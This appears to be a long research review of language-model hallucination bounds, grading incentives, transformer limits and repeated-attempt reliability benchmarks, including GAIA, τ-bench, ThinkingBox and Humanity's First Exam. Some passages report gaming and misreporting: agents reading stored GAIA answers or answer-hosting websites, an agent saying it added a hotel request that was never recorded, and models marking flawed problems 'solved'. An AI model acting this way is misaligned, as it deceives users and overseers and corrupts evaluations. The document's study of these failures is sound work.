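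A base model that predicts text well has to give some probability to these new facts. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. This differs from calibration of a model's stated confidence. A calibrated model must give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements it has not seen, but it has no way to distinguish the true ones. Since far more of them are false than true, nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

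With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of false statements that the model generates is at least

M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of training facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The formula assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also assumes error-free training data and a model that generates text without a prompt.

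This theorem is about recall. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, because the model can learn the rule behind them. They also say their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated.

The definition of truth in this line of work is another reason not to apply the bound to reasoning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" here is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, and a correct deduction that nobody had written down would count as a hallucination.

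### Generating answers and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. They compared two tasks, generating a valid statement and recognising whether a given statement is valid. In the second task, half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from real text and half are false ones picked at random. If c is the share that the model misclassifies, its error rate when generating is at least

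2c − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound follows from using the model itself as the classifier.

1. Accept a statement if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, and reject it otherwise.
2. Each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/E. The share of false statements accepted is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
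3. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ more than the probability that the model generates a rejected statement. Such a statement is either false, which is a generating error, or valid. There are at most V valid ones, each with a probability of 1/E or less, so together they add at most V/E.
4. The two shares therefore add up to no more than the generating error rate plus V/E and δ. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so c is half the sum of the shares, and rearranging gives the bound.

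A well-calibrated base model that misclassifies 5 per cent of statements will generate errors at least about 10 per cent of the time if false statements far outnumber valid ones. Kalai and colleagues also extended an earlier result, about facts that appear only once in the training data, to cover models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20 per cent of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

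The general bound covers reasoning as well as recall, but its size depends on the model. For example, older *trigram* models chose each word from only the previous two. If a sentence starts with "She" or "He" and later reaches "out of", a trigram model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem.

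The researchers saw a similar improvement when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the one D. The question was difficult partly because the models receive the word as tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters.

The bound also does not apply to every possible system. A program that answered questions only from a fixed database or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would predict text poorly, so it would not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

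### Why grading can reward a guess

The same paper argues that hallucinations persist after post-training partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

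A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and not answering scores zero. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The researchers want test questions to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

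In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

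The same incentive exists for mathematics or code graded only as right or wrong. It gives a reason to expect errors but does not prove that they must happen. The experiment also does not show how much hallucination would fall if test designers changed their scoring. OpenAI evidently considers more than accuracy scores. It released GPT-5-mini, which scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, because it abstained more and made far fewer errors.

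### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position combines its own numbers with those from other positions, all at the same time. One pass through the layers produces one new token. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no more layers, so the number of operations it can do one after another in one pass stays the same.

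*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, expresses this limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays fixed as the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and a gate may output the majority value of its inputs. In a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the usual proof. A small circuit of fixed depth can simulate each layer, and joining a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

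A person can track a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps by following one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this for lists of every length, if the standard conjectures about TC⁰ are right. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

The limit changes when the model can write intermediate steps and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of steps matters. For an input of length n:

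| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known practical example |
| About n | Tasks that track a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

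The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

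This result is the most directly about reasoning, and it is largely encouraging. It proves that suitable settings exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but it does not show that training will find them. Writing n steps creates n chances to make a mistake, so a model that can in principle follow the cups through 1,000 swaps may still lose track of the ball. Problems that need exponential time still need it, however the model writes out its reasoning.

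### Do errors fall into a few treatable types?

Arbuzov and colleagues begin with their own impossibility result, that no finite list of fixes can cover every kind of failure if new tasks and tools keep producing kinds that no existing fix covers. As with the diagonal argument, the uncovered failures may together be very rare. They argue that the problem becomes manageable in a single setting, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, where the same few types of error recur and each has a remedy.

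Some remedies work very well. Software can make formatting errors impossible by blocking every token that would break the required format. Letting a model run Python code raised its score on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, from 20.1 to 61.5 per cent. The code fixed only the arithmetic, and the remaining errors came mainly from misunderstanding the problem.

Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence that errors cluster is a catalogue of 17 error types in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026). The catalogue is based on 7,049 wrong answers from 83 models, although Arbuzov and colleagues report 10,000 or more. A language model described the first major error in each answer and then grouped the descriptions into broad categories, so the small number of types is partly a result of the method.

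The most common type is "Logical Reasoning Error", which covers any failure to draw a correct inference. This label describes what went wrong but not how to fix it. The evidence from programming has the same problem. Two types account for 86 per cent of failures on HumanEval, but one of them, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave a wrong result in a test. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves cite a study in which feedback from running the code helped with syntax errors but not logic errors.

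They also describe the catalogue as stable across models, but its categories are the same because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied one list to every model. The mix of errors varied. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku made relatively more logical errors and Mixtral 8x22B more computation errors. Other results better support the idea that errors are treatable. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, about 44 per cent of errors were more technical than logical, such as miscounting or leaving out a required part of the answer. Tools and format checks could plausibly remove many of these.

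Even if every type of error had a perfect remedy, a short list of remedies would not produce very high reliability. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reducing the error rate on hard decisions to a fraction q of its original level takes about C^(1 − q) remedies, where C is the number of error types. With 17 types, halving the error rate takes 5 remedies, cutting it to a tenth takes 13, and cutting it to a hundredth takes all 17.

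The formula relies on the assumption that a few types cause most errors. The researchers also assume that the number of known types grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Testing this would require counting new error types as failures accumulate, and they acknowledge that nobody has published such a count. They also have not tested the idea on agents that work for a long time with many tools, where new types of error may appear faster.

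## Have newer models become more consistent when they repeat a task?

Newer models are much more likely to succeed several times in a row on the same task, as we would expect if developers keep removing common types of error. Much of that gain comes from tasks that older models always failed and newer ones always solve. The number of tasks with mixed results, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, has fallen less. Mixed results are still common. In one test of business work, the agent with the highest success rate failed just over half of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts.

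### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, files or computer code, and people typically answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. The other set came from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test that Yao and colleagues used to introduce pass^k in 2024. Another group had found errors, such as wrong expected outcomes, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

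The researchers planned for every agent to attempt each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also simulated faults in a fifth of the agents' tool calls and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

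The researchers set the models to always choose the most likely token where they could. Reasoning models don't have this setting, so the researchers ran them with their providers' defaults. Most of the reasoning models in the study are recent, so the comparison may understate how much consistency has improved.

### Two corrections

The researchers corrected two problems in the study's preprint for the final version of June 2026, so figures from the preprint are unreliable. One problem was in the formula for outcome consistency. Pass-or-fail results with success rate p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is also the largest variance possible at that rate. The formula divided an estimate of the variance by this maximum and subtracted the result from 1. But the estimate included a standard small-sample adjustment, which multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs, or by 1.25 for five. For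 four successes in five runs, the adjustment raised the variance from 0.16 to 0.20, giving a score of 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25, which the software replaced with zero. Every other mixed result from five runs got the same score, so the measure could not distinguish an agent that usually succeeded from one that succeeded about half the time.

The final version leaves out the adjustment and divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. Four successes in five now score 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36, which equals (2p − 1)² when the success rate p is 0.8.

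The other problem was that agents could find the answers to GAIA. Each question was stored with its answer in a file, in a folder that agents could access. Some file paths included GAIA's name, which revealed that the question came from a well-known test. In many cases, agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the most common of these websites. According to Princeton's tracker, they also fixed faults that had held agents back, such as a missing piece of software that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

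The researchers' main conclusion held after corrections and the addition of newer models. Accuracy had risen steadily over two years, while their overall reliability score had risen only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Which measures improved?

Calibration improved most clearly. Early models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is much closer to their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

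Discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but did not change on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker was right 80.0 per cent of the time but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, when guessing would score 0.5. Its confidence therefore gave users almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

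Robustness to rewording improved modestly in the latest models, but it varied widely and had little connection with accuracy. Scores on the tracker ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and the lowest- and highest-scoring agents were both right slightly more than half the time. Rewording hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because an airline's tools allow only a few sensible actions, however the customer phrases a request, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search. Most agents already coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, so they had little room to improve there.

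Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Outcome consistency improved little, and even the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks. When agents repeated a task, they usually chose similar types of action but performed them in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used varied greatly between runs.

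Two OpenAI models released four months apart illustrate these trends. The table compares their τ-bench results from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
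| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |

On these tasks GPT-5.5 was better on every measure, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.03. The reason becomes clear when the scores are converted back into numbers of tasks. They fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper describes. A success rate of 79.5 per cent is then 62 successes in 78 attempts, and GPT-5.5's consistency score means that exactly five tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.2 had 47 successes and six mixed tasks. Only a few combinations produce these totals:

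| Result over three attempts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 12 or 13 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |
| Mixed | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Never solved | 7 or 8 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

Pass^3 therefore rose from at most 50 per cent to at least 69 per cent. The newer model had about six more tasks that it always solved, and nearly all of them replaced tasks that the older model had always failed. Outcome consistency barely changed because it gives a perfect score both to tasks that always fail and to tasks that always succeed. The size of the improvement is uncertain with only 26 tasks, but the example shows that a model can become much more dependable without becoming much more consistent.

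### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

A newer model's outcome consistency can fall because the model has improved. If a model never solves a certain task and its successor solves it four times in five, the successor is more useful, but outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. The table shows how the two measures change as the success rate on a task rises, assuming independent attempts.

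| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

As a model's success rate on a task rises, pass^5 rises too, but outcome consistency falls until the model succeeds half the time, then rises again. A new generation that goes from never solving many tasks to usually solving them will therefore seem no more consistent than the previous one, or even less consistent.

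The agents on Princeton's tracker follow this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 per cent, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, only slightly below the 0.87 of an agent with 79.0 per cent accuracy. The lowest consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy.

These figures also give an estimate of pass^2, the chance that two attempts both succeed. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average of p² over all tasks is

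accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency)/4

This slightly overestimates pass^2 when there are few attempts, but it is close enough for a comparison. Dividing the estimate by accuracy gives the chance that an agent that has just solved a task will solve it again.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Approximate pass^2 | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 12% | 70% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 39% | 78% |
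| 79.0% | 0.87 | 76% | 96% |

The weakest of these agents scores nearly as well as the strongest on outcome consistency, but about six times worse on pass^2. Reliability as measured by pass^2 has therefore risen along with accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a result is a success or a failure, to keep reliability separate from capability. Consistency is also valuable in itself. If an airline's AI agent approves a refund in three attempts out of five, two customers with identical cases may get different answers, which is unfair and could expose the airline to legal claims.

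But (2p − 1)² does not fully separate consistency from accuracy. For a given accuracy, an agent's average consistency is lowest when its success rate is the same on every task. That minimum is (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or 0.44, for an agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy, and zero for an agent with 50 per cent accuracy. The weaker agent is therefore guaranteed nearly half the maximum score because it usually fails. The researchers note this effect on GAIA's hardest questions, where some models were more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

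The researchers also found that small models are often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The same effect may explain this, because small models more often fail a task on every attempt, and the measure counts those failures as consistency. It may also be true, as the researchers suggest, that large models can solve a problem in more ways, which makes their results vary.

One way to adjust for accuracy is to measure how far each agent's consistency score is from the lowest score its accuracy allows towards a perfect score. The agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy covers 64 per cent of that distance, the one with 50.3 per cent accuracy covers 55 per cent, and the one with 79.0 per cent accuracy covers 80 per cent. The strongest agent is more consistent than its accuracy alone requires, but not dramatically so. This supports a narrow version of the Princeton conclusion, that agents' consistency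 has improved less than their accuracy.

The overall reliability score is weaker evidence because it averages three different measures. The first is robustness, which was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent and so had little room to rise. The second is a consistency score that combines outcomes, the order of actions and the use of computing resources. The third is based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the actual result. This third measure ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 across the tracker, and averaging partly hides that spread.

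### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when a model is always right, and that current models are far from this on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different patterns, like the imaginary Models A and B. A model that scores well on the original questions may also do badly when users phrase them differently.

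How well accuracy predicts consistency depends on how high the accuracy is. If attempts are independent and the average success rate is a, then pass^k, the average chance of solving a task on all k attempts, must lie between a^k and a. It equals a if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. At 79 per cent accuracy, pass^5 can be anything from 31 to 79 per cent, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed every time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, even pass^20 must be between 98 and 99.9 per cent.

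The objection therefore holds for very accurate models, at least on the kinds of question used to measure their accuracy. But repeated tests will remain informative as long as agents fail a fifth or more of their tasks.

### Twenty successes in a row

An agent that fails one attempt in ten will still succeed on five attempts in a row more than half the time, so finding occasional failures takes more repetition. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used twenty attempts per task. Their test, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The agent must follow company policy, use the company's software and ask a simulated customer or employee for missing details.

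The software restores the original records before each attempt, and a program checks the records that the agent leaves behind. It accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right result, but a missing, wrong or extra change fails the whole attempt. On 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet requirements, such as including a necessary warning.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains why reading the conversation is not enough. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking record is unchanged, which the guest would discover only on arrival.

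The first version of the test covered 12 models. GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate, 65.4 per cent. It solved 462 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 128 in all twenty attempts, a pass^20 of 25.2 per cent. A later version added newer models, including Claude Opus 5, whose success rate was only about one percentage point higher than GPT-5.4's but whose pass^20 was almost twice as high.

| Model | Success rate | Pass^20 |
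|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The newer Kimi and Claude models were far better than their predecessors at succeeding every time. Pass^20 rose more than fivefold from Kimi-K2.6 to Kimi-K3 and more than tripled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. These comparisons are approximate because the older models' figures come from the first version of the test. Opus 4.6's success rate was 37.9 per cent in that version and 32.1 per cent in the later one, a difference too small to account for the improvement.

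The table also shows why a success rate is a poor guide to repeatability. Kimi-K2.6 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same success rate on single attempts. Kimi-K2.6 solved 84.2 per cent of the tasks at least once, compared with 70.0 per cent for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 solved more than four times as many tasks on every one of the twenty attempts. Opus 4.6 would therefore be the better choice unless the user could check the results and retry.

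OpenAI's newer models succeeded less often on single attempts than the older GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6-sol 61.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 58.3 per cent. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the seven-point drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra.

But GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues published standard errors that depend on how much a model's success rate varies from task to task. At a given average, more variation between tasks means that more of them are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a is the success rate, s the standard error and N the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

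1 − 4 × [a(1 − a) − N × s²]

This comes to 0.63 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. Based on the same figures, the chance of two successes in a row is about 56 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 55 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The older model leads by seven points on one attempt but by only about one point on two, and GPT-6 Astra would probably be ahead over a longer series. GPT-6 Astra has more tasks that it fails on every attempt, but it is more likely to repeat a success on the tasks it can do.

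Newer models also make fewer harmful mistakes. Li and colleagues assigned each failed attempt one main fault. For o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, that fault was a change that left the records wrong in 28 per cent of failures, or about 22 per cent of all attempts. For Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, it was such a change in under 1 per cent of all attempts. Nearly all their failures began with an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not recover from.

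Training on this kind of work can improve both success and consistency. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with a reward for passing ThinkingBox's checks, its success rate rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent and its outcome consistency, calculated with the formula above, rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

Part of the variation in these results comes from the simulated user, which is also a language model and may phrase its replies differently each time. So pass^20 measures success over twenty slightly different conversations instead of twenty identical ones. Real customers also vary, so an agent has to cope with this.

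### Engineering problems with and without a flaw

Repeated tests of newer models on engineering problems gave more encouraging results, but also showed an unexplained failure. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, tested 14 models on difficult mechanics problems. One type involves a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Two independent calculation methods had to agree on every numerical answer in the key to within one part in a million, so errors in the key are unlikely to explain the results.

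Seven of the models attempted each of 25 solvable problems three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6-Sol, another OpenAI model, solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs. Their scores on the first run were too close to separate statistically, so a single run would have hidden most of the difference. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only 75 attempts, too few to show that its failures are very rare.

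The researchers also wrote 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid version and one made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In the valid version of the beam example, a gauge shows the left end lifting by 3.49 mm, as the other data require. In the flawed version, the same end has moved down by 2.84 mm. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed. The researchers counted a reply as a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

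At first, newer Claude models appeared much better at this than older ones. Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 flawed problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 and Sonnet 5 only 3. In two more runs, Opus 5 rejected 26 and 29, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected 29 and 28.

About a day after the first collection began, the researchers started another with the same instructions. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 27 of the 30 flawed problems, while Sonnet 5 rejected none of the 16 it received before reaching a usage limit. The gap between the Sonnet models held, though on fewer problems. But Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so the gap between them nearly disappeared.

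Opus 5 solved 28 of the 30 valid problems, compared with 29 the first time, so it had not become worse at mechanics in general. The model's reported name and the software that ran it were unchanged. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind that name or whether Opus 5 varies more than three runs had shown.

Random variation between replies does not plausibly explain the drop to 12 rejections. Opus 5 had rejected an average of 26 flawed problems in its first three runs. If it had the same chance of rejecting each problem, independently of the others, the probability of 12 or fewer rejections would be about three in a billion. Some cause must have affected many replies at once. A change to the model or its settings could explain this, but there is no direct evidence of either.

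The drop may reflect how Opus 5 reported flaws more than whether it noticed them. In the first collection, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model then solved a corrected version and marked the problem "solved". Software that read only this status would miss the warning in the reply. The researchers did not classify replies from the second collection this way, so it is unknown how many of Opus 5's 18 failures there were of this kind.

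Changing the form of the reply had a large effect. When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems and solved all 30 valid ones. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30 flawed problems, but it solved 19 valid ones, down from 24. Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 valid problems, down from 29. The best form of reply therefore differs between models, and a change that improves one measure can make another worse.

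Someone who tested Opus 5 only in the first collection would have concluded that it rejected most flawed problems and was far better at this than Opus 4.8. A score from repeated runs is evidence about the model as its provider served it at that time, and its behaviour may change without notice to users. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests regularly to catch declines that would otherwise go unnoticed.

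## Do the newest models get easy and reworded questions right every time?

The newest models still fail some questions that most people can answer in about a minute, but far fewer than the previous generation did. On a set of such questions, the best model in a November 2026 comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8 per cent of single attempts. For 92.4 per cent of the questions, it answered all four versions correctly four times each. Almost all its mistakes came from a few prompts that it failed every time, so asking again would not have fixed them.

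### How Humanity's First Exam works

Kelly and colleagues at Google started from simple mistakes by new models that people had shared on social media. They grouped the mistakes by narrow skill, such as counting objects, reordering letters and noticing a false assumption, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

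Each question belongs to a family of four prompts, the original and three variants that require the same skill. A variant may rename the characters, reorder the clauses or use a new picture, and may have a different answer. For example, one original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, while its variants ask about third letters, vowels and second consonants. The final test has 136 families, or 544 prompts, 58 per cent of which include an image.

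Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times. For each prompt, the researchers estimated pass^4 from the six attempts, then multiplied the four estimates in each family. The average over all families is the *family score*, the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right, four for each of four prompts. This measure is severe, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right scores only 33 per cent for that family.

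The five best models had success rates of 96 to 98 per cent, but their family scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent and averaged 85.8. Small differences between models were also larger on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

### Do the failures cluster?

If all sixteen answers were independent and equally likely to be right, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score would be 0.978^16, or about 70 per cent. Its actual score was 92.4 per cent, so its failures cluster. This may happen because the model repeats a mistake on one prompt, or because it fails several versions of the same question. To separate these effects, Kelly and colleagues raised the average pass^4 to the fourth power, which allows for repeated mistakes on a prompt but treats the four prompts in a family as independent.

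| Model | Success rate | Predicted family score, all answers independent | Predicted family score, only prompts independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
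| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

For the stronger models, the second prediction is within a few points of the actual score. Their mistakes are therefore heavily concentrated on particular prompts, and a mistake on one version of a question only slightly raises the chance of a mistake on another. For each of the twelve best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the question families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four prompts.

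The researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. They point out that the top models solved at least one prompt in nearly every family, but that is a lenient test of ability. The published figures for GPT-6.2 Astra fit only one pattern of results, in which it failed 11 prompts on all six attempts, failed another on five of the six, missed two more once each, and solved the other 530 every time. Something in the 12 prompts it failed at least five times was too hard for the model, even though it could usually answer other versions of the same questions.

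GPT-6.2 Astra therefore behaves much like the imaginary Model B, so neither voting nor retries would remove most of its failures. Most models are less extreme. On average across all 18, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed on every attempt, and the other half came from prompts that it failed on only some attempts.

Different models also tend to fail the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version. The 18 models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts but made only 11 mistakes on the other three prompts combined. A vote between models may not correct errors this widely shared.

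### Most mistakes involve pictures

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. That share is high partly because 58 per cent of the prompts include a picture, but models also scored lower on those prompts. The top nine models had family scores of 83 to 97 per cent on text alone and 64 to 89 per cent with pictures.

The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). In 40 per cent of cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was only off by one or had just one wrong element. Models repeatedly had trouble with objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring.

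Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each model and prompt, so the shares are approximate. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases and put the share of visual mistakes at 72 per cent.

Human raters were most accurate on pictures, at 84 per cent, and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, at 76 per cent, across the 315 questions the researchers considered for the test. On the original questions in the final test, the 18 models did better on mathematics and rule-following, averaging 98 per cent, than on pictures, where they averaged 83 per cent. The models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was the hardest skill for people.

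The best models also beat individual people, who answered 90.8 per cent of the final questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer repeatedly, so there is no human family score. If human errors were independent, a person at that accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since people's errors are likely to cluster too.

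### How much does extra reasoning help?

Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they write before answering. More reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematics and rule-following rose from 55.1 per cent at low effort to 97.5 per cent at high effort, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort added 28.5 percentage points on questions about following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. One likely reason is that a model can recheck its steps in a text task, but writing more doesn't help if it has misread the picture.

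Extra reasoning mainly made models more consistent on prompts they could already solve some of the time. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 per cent of single prompts at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and 90.7 per cent in all four (pass^4). At its highest effort, pass@4 was unchanged, while pass^4 rose to 97.5 per cent.

A little reasoning often provides most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash's family score rose from 8.0 per cent with no reasoning to 36.6 per cent at low effort and 44.7 per cent at high effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen wrote about 23 times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at low effort, but its family score was slightly lower, at 68.9 per cent compared with 70.2 per cent.

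### Questions chosen because models failed them

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They chose variants the same way, using seven models. The questions are easy for people, but they are not a fair sample of easy questions, so a 2 per cent failure rate on this test does not mean that a model fails 2 per cent of easy questions in everyday use.

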